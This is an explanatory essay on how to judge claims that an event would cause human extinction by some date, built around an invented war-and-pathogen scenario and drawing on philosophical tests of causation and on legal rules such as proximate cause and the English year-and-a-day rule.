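# What counts as a cause of human extinction: indirect pathways and time limits in existential-risk claims

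## What does it mean to say that something would cause human extinction?

Human extinction is the death of every human being. Scientists, philosophers and governments worry about a fairly stable list of events that might cause it, or at least do enormous damage. The US Congress wrote definitions of such threats into the U.S. Code in December 2022, and its examples included supervolcanoes, asteroid and comet collisions, nuclear war, pandemics, abrupt climate change and new technologies.

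Arguments about existential risk often rest on a claim of the form "X would cause human extinction by year T". If a sufficiently large asteroid hit and everyone died soon afterwards, the asteroid would clearly be the cause. The claim is harder to judge for most other candidates. A regional war or a financial crash would leave most people alive, and could end humanity only through hunger, failing states, or a weapon used years later. In such an *indirect pathway*, the first event, or *trigger*, leads to extinction only through *intermediate effects*. Two people can agree on everything that would happen along the pathway and still disagree about whether the trigger would have caused extinction, or caused it by year T.

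They may be disagreeing about any of three parts of the sentence. Writers use "human extinction" and its near-synonyms for several different outcomes. "Would cause" can mean anything from "would kill everyone" to "would make extinction a little more likely". "By year T" sets a calendar date, though people often have another kind of time limit in mind.

### An invented scenario

The following history is hypothetical. In 2030 a limited nuclear war breaks world trade and ruins harvests, and by 2034 15% of all people are dead. In 2039 an armed group in a failed state releases an engineered pathogen (a germ altered to make it more dangerous), which kills 95% of the remaining people by 2041. The population falls below 5,000 in 2070, and the last person dies in 2075. Each step depends on the one before. If trade and harvests had stayed intact, the state would not have failed and the group would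 never have obtained the pathogen.

If we start from about 8.5 billion people and ignore births, the war and the hunger after it kill roughly 1.3 billion, the pathogen kills about 6.9 billion, and some 360 million are still alive in 2041, roughly the present population of the United States. For humanity to go extinct, these survivors of the war and the first wave of the epidemic must also die, without leaving descendants. To get from 360 million to 5,000 by 2070, the population must shrink by nearly a third every year for 29 years. Anyone making a real argument for extinction would have to explain this decline, which the scenario only stipulates, and the explanation would probably be the hardest part.

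RAND (2024), an American research institute, assessed global catastrophic risks for the Department of Homeland Security and described two ways a collapse of civilization might lead to extinction. Survivors might lose the ability to deal with other dangers, such as an approaching asteroid, or they might still have nuclear materials or pathogens.

### Which outcome?

In the strict sense, extinction comes in 2075, when the population reaches zero. RAND notes that some researchers instead count a population under 5,000 as extinct, as did the forecasting tournament described in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. By that standard, extinction comes in 2070. Near-extinction is a better name for this, since a few thousand people on a remote island could in principle survive for centuries, or recover. Losing the ability to reproduce does not by itself make a population extinct either.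 *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats loss of reproductive viability as a separate condition, because whether the population then falls to zero depends on assumptions about biology and about what technology the survivors still have.

*Existential catastrophe* is a wider term than *human extinction*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom applies it to the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and to "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Toby Ord, also a philosopher, defines it more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) divides such catastrophes into extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, and a permanent dystopia in which civilization survives in a terrible form. People would still be alive in the last two, possibly in large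 numbers.

*Homo sapiens* could also disappear without a catastrophe, for example by slowly evolving into some other intelligent species. Bostrom and Ord both count our successors as part of humanity, as the research group Convergence Analysis points out.

The difference between human extinction and existential catastrophe matters most for threats that might ruin the future without killing everyone. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives the example of extreme climate change that permanently and massively cuts the number of people the Earth can support, without making extinction happen sooner. That would be an existential catastrophe in both Bostrom's and Ord's senses. It would not count as existential risk under the U.S. Code, which restricts that term to "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". So when Lloyd Austin, as US secretary of defense,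 called climate change an existential threat, a listener could not tell from the adjective alone whether he meant that it could cause human extinction.

A *global catastrophe* is an event that kills a large share of humanity. Many forecasters require at least 10% of all people to die within five years, which would mean 850 million deaths in a population of 8.5 billion. According to the review *Extinction of the human species*, Bostrom and Milan Ćirković proposed a much lower threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage. RAND observes that the influenza pandemic of 1918–1920 meets the lower threshold, as do several wars and famines, and that cancer kills about 10 million people every year. The higher threshold may exclude every event in recorded history. Astral Codex Ten notes that the Black Death and the wars of Genghis Khan each killed about 20% of humanity, but over decades,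 so the five-year limit may exclude them both.

*Civilizational collapse*, finally, is the worldwide failure of government and of industrial food, water and power systems. It is a condition of societies and has no fixed death toll. RAND defines it more loosely, as a fairly rapid social and political disintegration that usually comes with mass death and economic decline. Collapse becomes an existential catastrophe only if it is both global and irreversible, as the EA Forum's *Existential catastrophe* makes explicit. Economic collapse alone is not civilizational collapse. In the scenario, trade and harvests fail soon after 2030, but the armed group of 2039 operates in "a failed state", which implies that other states still function.

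| Outcome | What has to be true | When the scenario meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | At least 10% of people die within five years | By 2034 |
| Civilizational collapse | Government and industrial food, water and power fail worldwide | Probably 2039–2041 |
| Existential catastrophe | Humanity permanently loses its long-term potential | Disputed: anywhere from 2030 on |
| Near-extinction | Fewer than 5,000 people are alive | 2070 |
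| Extinction | Nobody is alive | 2075 |

The dispute in the middle row comes from hindsight. Greaves distinguishes definitions based on how things turn out from definitions based on what one could expect at the time. In hindsight, the war of 2030 looks like the existential catastrophe, since it led to the loss of everything humanity might have gone on to do. On the definition Greaves leans towards, an existential catastrophe has to wipe out a large fraction of the *expected* value of humanity's future, where "large" might mean 50% or 90%. A limited war that left 85% of people alive would probably not have done that when it happened, but the pathogen might have.

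Swapping one outcome for another can therefore turn a false claim into a true one. In this history, "the war will lead to human extinction by 2050" is false, while "the war will lead to a global catastrophe by 2050" is true, because the catastrophe happens sixteen years before the deadline. Evidence for a catastrophe is also not enough to show extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that global disruption does not imply collapse and that collapse does not imply extinction, since people live in many places, depend on infrastructure to different degrees, and can adapt. Someone who has shown that a trade collapse would starve a billion people still has to make nearly all of the argument for extinction.

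### Two kinds of time limit

The phrase "by year T" can't be dropped, because humanity will go extinct at some point whatever anyone does, as Greaves remarks, if only because the universe will eventually run down to a state in which nothing can live. The catastrophe would be *premature* extinction. To say that X would cause human extinction is to say that X would make it happen sooner, so the claim always refers to a date, at least implicitly.

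The usual time limit is a *deadline*, the date by which the outcome must have happened for the claim to be true. An *attribution window* is the longest gap between a cause and an effect at which the effect still counts as a result of the cause. In the scenario, the last death comes 45 years after the war and 36 years after the release of the pathogen. Extinction happens well before a deadline of 2100, but with an attribution window of 40 years, only the pathogen can count as its cause.

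Unlike a fixed deadline, a window moves with the date of the trigger. Suppose the same events began thirty years later, with the war in 2060 and the last death in 2105. Extinction would then come after the 2100 deadline, even though the events caused one another in the same way. The result under the 40-year window would not change.

Most claims state a deadline but no window, meaning a limit on the time between the event and the extinction. Readers then tend to assume one without noticing. Someone who objects that the war was over decades before the last person died is assuming a short window, and will go on disagreeing with someone who assumes a long one, even if they agree on the deadline.

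A deadline also has to specify which event must happen by then. A prediction of extinction by 2050 might require the last death by that date, or only the trigger, or the *point of no return*, after which extinction can no longer be prevented though people are still alive. That moment could pass unnoticed. Greaves describes a case called Secret lock-in, in which a dictatorship takes over the world and people organise a resistance to overthrow it. The regime's technology has made its rule permanent from the start, but only its inner core knows this. Intuitively, the catastrophe happens at the takeover, years or generations before anyone else finds out, if they ever do. Similarly, the survivors of 2041 could be rebuilding farms and clinics when extinction is already unavoidable.

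### What "cause" could mean

The words "would cause" can conceal a plain ambiguity about probability. Write X for the trigger and E for extinction by the deadline. One number is P(E | X), the probability of extinction if the trigger happens. Another is the probability that both happen:

P(X and E) = P(X) × P(E | X)

Suppose a war has a 10% chance of happening, and extinction would follow such a war one time in a thousand. The probability that the war happens and extinction follows is then one in ten thousand. Two people who quote "one in a thousand" and "one in ten thousand" may therefore agree entirely, if the first means the probability of extinction given the war and the second means the probability of both. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish these probabilities, and add that the multiplication proves nothing about causes. Showing causation also requires an account of how the catastrophe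 contributes to the final outcome.

They are right to add it, because P(E | X) can be high even when X is only a symptom. Suppose the public in Secret lock-in discovers that the dictatorship is permanent. The discovery is excellent evidence of a bleak future but does not contribute to it.

Even real causal influence can be too weak a criterion for saying that something would cause extinction. Greaves imagines that helping somebody across a road changes who meets whom, which people are later born and, a century on, whether a tyrant takes over the world. In one sense the act brought about the tyranny, but hardly anyone would call that act a catastrophe. As one remedy, Greaves considers counting only causal chains that are predictable or that would survive small changes in the starting conditions. That seems sensible for the road-crossing but is awkward for indirect pathways, many of which are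 neither very predictable nor very robust.

The war, the economic collapse and the pathogen could each be called the cause of the extinction in the scenario. The war is the obvious candidate because none of the rest would have happened without it (lawyers call this the but-for test). Yet it left 85% of people alive, and nobody in 2030 could have named the armed group or its pathogen. The economic collapse turned a limited war into a worldwide famine and broke the state in which the group was operating. But the collapse was a result of the war, and one might doubt whether it deserves more blame than the war itself. The pathogen killed more than five times as many people as the war and the famine together, and somebody chose to release it. But it also left 360 million people alive, and a better-fed world with working governments might have contained it.

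Two variants make the question harder. In the first, if the war of 2030 had not happened, another would have broken out in 2032 with the same effects on trade and harvests, and humanity would still have died out, perhaps two years later. In the second, the armed group would have released the pathogen in 2039 even without a war. Whether humanity would still have died out depends on how well a world at peace, with its hospitals, laboratories and food stores intact, would have coped with the epidemic.

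## Which tests decide whether an early event caused a later extinction?

In the invented history, humanity would not have died out without the war of 2030, and for many people that is enough to show that the war caused the extinction. The two variants are harder to judge. In the *backup war*, an equally damaging war would have come in 2032 if the 2030 war had not happened. In the *independent release*, the armed group releases its pathogen even in peacetime. In a third case, *twin wars*, two unconnected wars begin in the same week of 2030, and either alone would have broken world trade and ruined the harvests.

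Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have developed several tests of causation, largely to handle cases like these. The tests all give the same answer for the original history but different answers for some of the variants.

### Would it have happened anyway?

The but-for test goes back to David Hume, who wrote in 1748 that without the cause the effect "never had existed". Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, made the idea precise. On his account, extinction *depends causally* on an earlier war if humanity survives in the possible worlds without the war that otherwise most resemble ours. Normally these worlds match real history until just before the war, then diverge.

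The same rule separates causes from symptoms. A barometer reading depends on the air pressure, but not the other way around. If the needle had stood higher, the closest possible world would be one with the same air pressure and a faulty barometer.

In the original history, the extinction depends on the war, the collapse of trade, the release of the pathogen, and even the births of the armed group's leaders. Lewis accepts all of these as causes, because he wants to say what makes something *one of* the causes, however uninteresting it is.

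The simple test fails in the case of the backup war. Without the war of 2030, the war of 2032 would have led to extinction anyway, so the extinction does not depend on the war that actually started it. Lewis therefore treats dependence as enough for causation but does not require it. He requires a chain of events, each of which depends on the one before. In this case, the chain runs through the closing of the world's main ports in 2030. The closure depended on the war, and the extinction depended on the closure, because if the ports had somehow stayed open, the war of 2030 would still have taken place and prevented the war of 2032, and trade would have survived. The war of 2030 therefore counts as a cause. This answer seems right, though to reach it we have to imagine a war that leaves the ports open and still prevents the later war.

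The method fails for twin wars. If either war had not happened, the other would have closed the same ports, so no chain of dependence starts from either. Lewis set such cases aside in a footnote as useless for testing a theory, saying he lacked firm naive opinions about them. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, call this arbitrary because almost everyone else firmly regards both factors as causes. Courts have often treated both as causes too, for example when two fires merge and destroy a house.

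One way to rescue the but-for test is to describe the effect in more detail. Without the war of 2030, the backup war would still have wiped out humanity, but perhaps in 2077, so "the extinction of 2075" does depend on the war of 2030. Lewis went further in his 2000 account of causal influence, in which, roughly, one event causes another if changing when and how the first happens would change when and how the second happens. Wright and Puppe object that with enough detail, anything becomes a cause. If we describe an injury as one suffered by a person wearing a hat, then putting on the hat helped to cause it. The objection also applies to extinction, because hardly anyone who worries about extinction is worried about the difference between 2075 and 2077, unless a deadline falls between them.

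### Parts of a sufficient set

Other tests start from what is sufficient for the effect. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, gives the example of a short circuit that sets a house on fire. The short circuit was sufficient for the fire when combined with flammable material and the absence of a well-placed sprinkler, which would have put the fire out. Those other conditions would not have started a fire without the short circuit, though a fire could have started in another way, such as from an overturned oil stove. Mackie calls a factor like the short circuit an *INUS condition*: an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

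Formally, let A be the candidate cause, R the rest of its set, and S all the other sets of conditions that would produce the effect E. Then A is an INUS condition of E if

(A and R) or S

is necessary and sufficient for E, while neither A alone nor R alone is sufficient. If A is the war, R includes a food supply that depends on trade, a pathogen within reach of a small group, and governments too weak to contain it once trade has failed. S includes a large enough asteroid. We need not be able to list everything in R and S. Mackie points out that ordinary causal claims leave these gaps open, and gives the example of an economist who says that restricting credit causes unemployment, without claiming that it always does or that nothing else could.

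As an INUS condition, the war is the kind of event that can cause an extinction. According to Mackie, saying that it did so on this occasion usually also implies that A happened, that R was present, and that no complete set without A was present. The backup war does not violate the last condition. Mackie discusses two criminals whose boss would have sent others if they had not committed the crime. The two still caused it, because the alternative set required their absence and so was never complete. Similarly, the backup war required that the war of 2030 not happen, so its set was never complete either.

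In twin wars, two complete sets are present at once, so neither war meets Mackie's third requirement. His own example is a man shot by a firing squad, with two bullets passing through his heart simultaneously. Mackie thinks we would hesitate to say that either bullet caused the death, and that we are free to make a rule for such cases. So "almost everyone" in Wright and Puppe's reply to Lewis is probably too strong.

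Wright does make a rule. In 1985 he proposed the *NESS test*, for "necessary element of a sufficient set", building on a definition in H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law*. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, describe it as the most successful and influential work of its time on causation in tort law. A condition c caused E if there is a set of conditions such that

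- every condition in the set was actually present,
- the set is sufficient for E, and
- the set without c is not sufficient for E.

The war only has to be necessary for the sufficiency of *one* such set, whereas the but-for test requires it to be necessary for the extinction itself. For twin wars, we can form one set that includes the first war but not the second, and another that includes the second but not the first, so each war is a cause.

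An event is "sufficient" here only if the whole causal process has run its course. Wright and Puppe imagine someone who drinks a lethal poison and is beheaded before it takes effect. The poison guaranteed death, but the process of dying from it was never completed, so only the beheading is a cause. Likewise, an asteroid that hits Earth in 2080, after everyone has already died, is not a cause of the extinction, even if it would certainly have killed everyone.

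The NESS test also covers contributions that are neither necessary nor sufficient on their own. If a motion needs two votes and receives three, it would have passed without any single one of the votes, but each vote is a necessary part of a pair that is sufficient to pass it. Similarly, three harvest failures could each help cause a famine that any two of them would have caused.

Wright and Puppe disagree about a more lopsided case. Suppose world trade breaks down once 20% of the harvest is lost, and the war destroys 20% while an unrelated crop disease destroys another 10%. Wright would count the disease as a cause because, if we describe the war's damage only as "at least 10%", the disease is needed to reach 20%. Puppe doesn't accept this argument, because the war's damage was enough by itself. On Wright's view, nearly everything that reduced the food supply before a famine is among its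 causes, so calling something a cause tells us little until we also know how much it contributed.

### A model with one fact held fixed

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a third kind of test, whose versions Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, calls by far the most influential accounts of causation. They represent a history by variables and by equations that show how each variable depends on the others. For the backup war, each variable equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

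| Variable | Event | Equation | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| W30 | War in 2030 | W30 = 1 | 1 |
| W32 | War in 2032 | W32 = 1 − W30 | 0 |
| C | Collapse of trade and harvests | C = max(W30, W32) | 1 |
| P | Release of the pathogen | P = C | 1 |
| E | Extinction | E = min(C, P) | 1 |

The last equation contains an assumption: extinction requires both the pathogen and a collapsed world that cannot contain it.

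*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern 2015) gives the simplest version of the definition. X caused E if three conditions hold. First, X and E both happened. Second, for some set of other variables, possibly empty, changing X while holding that set at its actual values would prevent E. Third, X contains no superfluous parts, so if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, "dropping a cigarette and sneezing" does not count as a cause.

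If we set W30 to 0 and let everything else follow, W32 becomes 1, the collapse and the release still happen, and E stays at 1, so the but-for test fails. If we instead hold W32 at its actual value of 0 and set W30 to 0, there is no war, and C, P and E are all 0. The war of 2030 therefore counts as a cause. Most people would defend this verdict in the same way, by pointing out that the war of 2032 never happened.

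We model the twin wars with two variables, both equal to 1. If we hold the second war at its actual value, C stays at 1 whatever we do to the first, so neither war is a cause by itself. Changing both together prevents the extinction, so the pair is the cause and each war is *part* of it. The earlier versions of the definition, from 2001 and 2005, let us suppose that the second war did not happen, which makes each war a cause by itself. This difference matters little. Halpern remarks that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in the new sense.

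The independent release is harder to judge. P is now 1 with or without the war. If a world at peace would have contained the epidemic, E = min(C, P) still holds, and there is no extinction without the war. If peace would have made no difference, the equation is E = P, and extinction does not depend on the war.

A more detailed model of that last case gives a different result. The war and famine killed about 1.3 billion people, and extinction requires that they be dead too. Let F mean that the war and famine kill this group, G that the pathogen kills them instead, and H that everyone else dies. Extinction happens if H is true and either F or G is true. G is false, because these people were dead before the pathogen was released. If we keep G false and remove the war, 1.3 billion people are left alive, so the war is a cause of the extinction. By the same argument, a fatal car crash in 2038 is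 also a cause if its victim would otherwise have died in the epidemic.

The detailed model may be a bad one. Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, holds that an appropriate model leaves out possibilities too remote to take seriously, and a plague that spares exactly the people whom a famine would have killed looks like one of these. But Halpern needs an equally odd possibility for a standard example, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. To show that Suzy's throw broke the bottle, Halpern supposes that Suzy doesn't throw and that Billy's accurate throw still fails to hit. For claims about extinction, the coarser model still seems better, since the war made no difference to whether anyone would be left.

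The definition of causation does not determine which model to use, so that choice is a matter of judgement. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, accept that one event can cause another in one model and not in a closely related one. They consider this an advantage because it focuses the argument on which model better represents the world. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011) concedes that this dependence on the model also makes verdicts about causes partly subjective.

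### Risks that have not happened

These tests all concern events that have already happened. In 2029 nobody knows whether the war will happen, whether a second one would replace it, or what any armed group will do, so there are no actual values to hold fixed. Halpern and Pearl describe their definition as *retrospective* and contrast it with the *prospective* question of whether one thing could bring about changes in another. Lewis also limited his 1973 analysis to a deterministic world.

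The natural prospective test is that a cause raises the probability of its effect. As a first attempt, X is a cause of E if

P(E | X) > P(E | not X).

This would count mere symptoms as causes, such as the public's discovery in Secret lock-in. The test therefore has to compare making X happen with preventing it, leaving everything earlier unchanged. Suppose that, judged in 2029, the probability of extinction by 2100 is 4 in 1,000 if the war takes place and 1 in 1,000 if somebody prevents it. The war then counts as a potential cause, although extinction would almost certainly not follow it. No one has to know the pathway in advance, and a single probability can cover the many unlikely ways a war might lead to extinction.

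This test is better suited to making decisions than to judging what caused a past event. If a war in 2032 is certain to replace a war prevented in 2030, the 2030 war does not raise the probability of extinction. That seems wrong as an account of what caused the extinction, but it is right for someone deciding in 2029 whether to pay for prevention, because preventing the 2030 war alone would delay extinction by about two years.

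A cause can lower the probability of its effect. Suppose a war in 2030 has a 60% chance of breaking world trade, but prevents a war in 2032 that would have had a 90% chance. The 2030 war makes a collapse less likely, but if trade then breaks down because of it, it still caused the collapse. An event can also raise the probability of extinction without causing it. For example, a war might leave warheads unguarded, and then an unrelated asteroid kills everyone. Forecasts of "extinction caused by war" therefore need probabilities to decide what to prevent and a retrospective test to decide which outcomes to count.

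The table applies each test to one question: did the war of 2030, or either of the twin wars, cause the extinction?

| Test | Original history | Backup war | Twin wars | Independent release, peace would have contained it | Independent release, peace would not have helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Lewis's chain of dependence | Yes | Yes | Set aside by Lewis | Yes | No |
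| Mackie's INUS account | Yes | Yes | Unclear for either war; yes for the pair | Yes | No |
| NESS | Yes | Yes | Yes, each | Yes | No, if we ignore who died of what |
| Halpern's 2015 definition | Yes | Yes | Each is part of the cause | Yes | No in the coarse model, yes in the detailed one |
| Probability-raising | Yes | No, if the second war was certain | No, if the other war was certain | Yes | No |

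### Does causation pass down a chain?

People often argue for an indirect pathway one link at a time. They might say that war would cause collapse, collapse would cause the release of a pathogen, and the pathogen would cause extinction, so war would cause extinction. They assume that causation is *transitive*, meaning that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. Lewis made transitivity part of his definition of causation. Hitchcock uses two examples to argue that causation is not transitive.

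In the first case, from Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation*, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to survive, but the boulder did not cause the hiker to survive. In the second, a dog bites a right-handed terrorist on the right hand, so he presses the detonator with his left. The bite caused the left-handed press, and that press caused the explosion, but the bite did not cause the explosion.

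Hitchcock replaces transitivity with the requirement of an *active route* from the early event to the late one. A route is active if the late event still depends on the early one when the events on any other routes are held at what actually happened. In the backup-war example, the war of 2030 passes this test because the extinction depends on it when the war of 2032 is held at "did not happen". The dog bite fails because it changes only which hand presses the button, and the explosion depends only on whether some hand does.

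An extinction chain breaks, as in the dog-bite case, when the trigger changes only *how* an intermediate effect happens and the next link depends only on *whether* it happens. Suppose the group would have released its pathogen anyway, and the war only changed which city it chose. If the choice of city made no difference to the deaths, the war caused the release from that city and the release caused the extinction, but the war did not cause the extinction. If the war also gave the group a deadlier strain, and only that strain could have ended humanity, the extinction does depend on the war. Anyone who joins two links should therefore check that the trigger explains the feature of the intermediate effect that the next link depends on.

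The reasoning in the boulder case also applies to the claim that a disaster made humanity safer. Suppose a war frightens governments into storing grain, and the grain carries everybody through bad harvests that the war itself causes. The war led to the stores and the stores saved lives, but the war saved nobody, because it also caused the danger that the grain protected them from. If the same grain later feeds people through an unrelated volcanic winter, the war did help them survive that winter.

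Neither counterexample affects the original history, where the extinction depends on the war directly as well as through each link, so the but-for test is enough there. That dependence is hard to show in practice because separate evidence for each link may concern different kinds of collapse.

In this history, the war contributes largely by destroying a state that would have stopped the group. Philosophers call this *double prevention*: A prevents B from preventing C. Hall finds that in such cases the but-for idea conflicts with transitivity and with the idea that an unbroken local process connects a cause to its effect. No such process connects a distant battlefield to a laboratory whose guards have left.

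Skow (2023), in *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, proposes that an event causes an outcome if it stops a protection already at work, but not if it acts before the protection has begun. On that view, a war that drives guards from a laboratory helps cause the release of a pathogen, but a war that cancels a vaccine programme due to start in 2035 does not help cause the epidemic. The distinction may fit how people talk, but it looks unhelpful for judging extinction risk, since the missing vaccine could matter far more than the missing guards.

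None of these tests sets a time limit. The 45 years between the war and the last death do not change the result of any test, so an attribution window is an additional rule, as are the limits that lawyers call proximate cause.

### Why one condition becomes "the" cause

Even when every test counts the war, the collapse and the release as causes, people will want to name one of them as the cause. Lewis says we may pick the abnormal condition, the one under human control, the one we think good or bad, or just the one we want to talk about. He calls this "invidious discrimination" and leaves it out of his theory. But Hart and Honoré, as Lipton explains, held that the ordinary distinction between causes and "mere conditions" is often a matter of fact, and that the law can build on it.

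Experiments support the idea that norms affect which events people call causes. In 2008 the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser gave people a story about a receptionist's pens, which administrative assistants are allowed to take and professors are not. A professor and an assistant each take one, and later there is no pen left for an important message. Participants tended to agree that the professor had caused the problem and to disagree that the assistant had, although the shortage depended equally on both. Thomas Icard, Jonathan Kominsky and Knobe reported in 2017 that when either act alone would have been enough, breaking a norm makes someone seem *less* of a cause.

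Human extinction is very different from missing pens, but people would probably judge the invented history in a similar way. Most would probably call the release of the plague the cause, because it is rare, deliberate and monstrous. They would treat the world's dependence on traded food as a background condition because it is normal, even though the extinction depended on it just as much.

Mackie's idea of a *causal field* explains how reasonable people can choose different causes for the same extinction. When we ask for a cause, we compare cases, and whatever all the cases share cannot be the answer. A dose of radiation may explain why a man developed skin cancer now and not earlier in his life, but it can't explain why he developed it when other people exposed to the same radiation did not. Similarly, someone who asks why humanity died out in a world of failed states, when it might have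 recovered, will point to the pathogen. Someone who compares the history with one in which the peace of 2029 lasted will point to the war.

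## How do law, medicine and disaster statistics assign deaths at the end of a long chain?

Unlike philosophers, who can leave a hard case unsettled, juries, doctors completing death certificates and governments publishing death tolls have to reach an answer, so they use working rules for deaths that come long after the event that led to them. These rules give different answers for the invented history. A criminal court would probably trace the deaths back only as far as the armed group that released the pathogen in 2039. Under a rule modelled on death certificates, the cause would be the war of 2030. A statistician's answer would depend mostly on how many years of deaths they counted.

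### Cause in fact and proximate cause

Courts in Britain, the Commonwealth and the United States usually split causation into two requirements, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. The defendant's act must be a *cause in fact* of the harm, which judges normally check with the but-for test. It must also be a *proximate cause*, close enough to the harm for a court to hold the defendant responsible.

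Courts need the second requirement because the first is too broad. *Causation Requirements in Tort and Insurance Law Practice* (Swisher, 2007) quotes an earlier scholar's complaint that the but-for test alone would make people liable for acts "very remote in time and space". One of the cruder limits judges have tried comes from an 1866 New York case about a fire that spread through a neighbourhood, in which the court restricted liability to the first house that burned. *Relative Proximity and Proximate Causation* (Abrams, 2023) notes that every other jurisdiction has rejected this rule. Under the same principle, a war could be the cause of a collapse in trade but never of the famine that followed.

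Judges now rely more on foreseeability. Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, describes proximate cause as a way of limiting responsibility to foreseeable risks. Massachusetts courts, for example, require the general character of the harm to be foreseeable, but not the particular act that produced it. The result can therefore depend heavily on how we describe the harm. In 2030, many people could have foreseen that a war that ruined world trade would leave some governments too weak to secure dangerous materials, even though nobody could have foreseen that this group would release this germ.

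The passage of time matters less than whether the original emergency is over. Abrams describes a case that began with a pump fire at a Texaco plant in 1989. After the fire was out, an employee, Sue Allbritton, took a shortcut over ground still wet from the firefighting, slipped, and sued the maker of the pump. The Texas Supreme Court held that the defective pump was too remote a cause, partly because the crisis had passed by then. The five years between the end of the famine and the release of the pathogen seem different, because the state where the group operated had still not recovered from the war.

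Two other legal rules bear on the scenario. A defendant is responsible for the full injury even if the victim was unusually vulnerable, for example because of a thin skull. By analogy, whoever started the war could not use the world's unusual dependence on traded food as a defense. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an extraordinarily large natural event releases a defendant from responsibility if it comes between the act and the harm. A huge volcanic eruption in 2035 might therefore release whoever started the war, even if people would have survived the eruption in a world at peace.

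### The last free act

A deliberate act by someone else is the classic way to break a legal chain of causation. English judges ask whether the later act was "free, deliberate and informed". In a 2007 House of Lords case, a man prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to another man, who injected himself and died. The court held that the supplier had not caused the death, because the user knew what he was doing.

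In *Benjamin Field And The King* (2026), the Court of Appeal applied this principle broadly. In 2019 a jury convicted Field of murdering Peter Farquhar, who died after taking a sedative with whisky. The jury must have accepted that Field supplied the whisky and secretly wanted Farquhar to die. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction, in part because Farquhar knew he was drinking whisky, and Field's hidden intention did not make that choice any less free, deliberate or informed. An earlier panel of the court had reached the opposite conclusion in 2021, so the judges let prosecutors take the question to the Supreme Court.

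A deliberate act does not always break the chain, though. In September 2015, Berlinah Wallace threw sulphuric acid over Mark van Dongen, leaving him paralysed, nearly blind and in constant pain. Fifteen months later, Belgian doctors lawfully ended his life at his request. The trial judge withdrew the murder charge, reasoning that van Dongen's choice and the doctors' act had broken the causal link between the attack and his death. The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in *Wallace, R v* (2018), holding that a jury could find that van Dongen's request was a direct response to his injuries and that the attack had contributed significantly to his death.

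The armed group of 2039 is much more like the heroin user than like van Dongen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a later act breaks the chain only if the person acts after the defendant, contributes significantly to the harm, is a responsible agent, acts voluntarily and without coercion, is highly culpable, and has a motive that the defendant did not supply. Someone who deliberately releases a plague would normally meet all these conditions, so a court would probably treat the release as the legal cause and the war as background.

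Small changes to the story would alter that verdict without changing the number of deaths. If looters had broken open a freezer without knowing what was in it, they would have been careless at most, and mere negligence does not break the chain. If the group had wanted revenge for the war, the war would have supplied its motive.

Courts also disagree about whether a foreseeable crime breaks the causal chain. Abrams gives the example of a driver who hit another car at 107 miles per hour while using a Snapchat filter that displayed her speed. A trial court decided her criminal driving broke the chain between the app and the crash. The Georgia Supreme Court sent the case back because the test was whether a prudent manufacturer would have foreseen the risk. Under the Georgia approach, leaders who started a war knowing it would leave pathogens unguarded might still be responsible for what a terrorist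 did with them.

Abrams argues that a court should start with the injury and trace its causes backwards, stopping as soon as it reaches someone who can bear the responsibility. Anyone working backwards from 2075 would reach the armed group first and have no reason to continue to the war. This procedure is sensible for deciding whom to punish or who should pay, but bad for deciding what to prevent, because stopping the war might have been far easier than finding one small group in a failed state nine years later.

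Legal experts doubt that proximate cause is purely a matter of fact. Knobe and Shapiro (2021), in *Proximate Cause Explained*, conclude that such judgements are often deeply normative. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of US law many judges follow, has mostly replaced the term with "scope of liability". A claim that the pathogen was the proximate cause of the extinction could therefore be correct about blame but of little use to someone trying to reduce the risk of extinction.

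### The year-and-a-day rule

For centuries English law also had an attribution window. Under the *year-and-a-day rule*, an attacker could not be guilty of homicide if the victim survived the injury for more than a year and a day. The Law Reform Commission of Hong Kong's *Report on the Year and a Day Rule in Homicide* (1997) traces the rule to the Statute of Gloucester of 1278, which gave a victim's relatives a year and a day to begin a private prosecution. This was at first only a filing deadline, and there is evidence from 1321 that the Crown could still prosecute after it had passed. By 1557 a legal textbook defined homicide as requiring the death itself to occur within the period.

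This could produce strange results. In a 1908 case, a father stood trial for the manslaughter of his infant child, who had been beaten in November 1906 and December 1907 and died in March 1908. The appeal judges held that the jury could not convict him if the first beating alone had caused the death, because a death that came so late "must be attributed to some other cause".

The usual justification for the year-and-a-day rule was that medieval medicine could not show what had killed someone so long after an injury. Life-support machines made the rule very hard to defend. Michael Gibson died in 1993 after 16 months on life support, and his attacker went to prison for only two years, for grievous bodily harm. According to The Independent's *Move to end year-and-a-day rule for murder*, the public outcry led the Home Secretary to ask for a review. The government accepted in July 1995 that the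 rule should go, as Hansard (1995) records, and Parliament abolished it in the *Law Reform (Year and a Day Rule) Act 1996* (1996). If more than three years separate the injury from the death, a prosecution now needs the Attorney General's consent. Without the change, no court could have tried Berlinah Wallace for murder.

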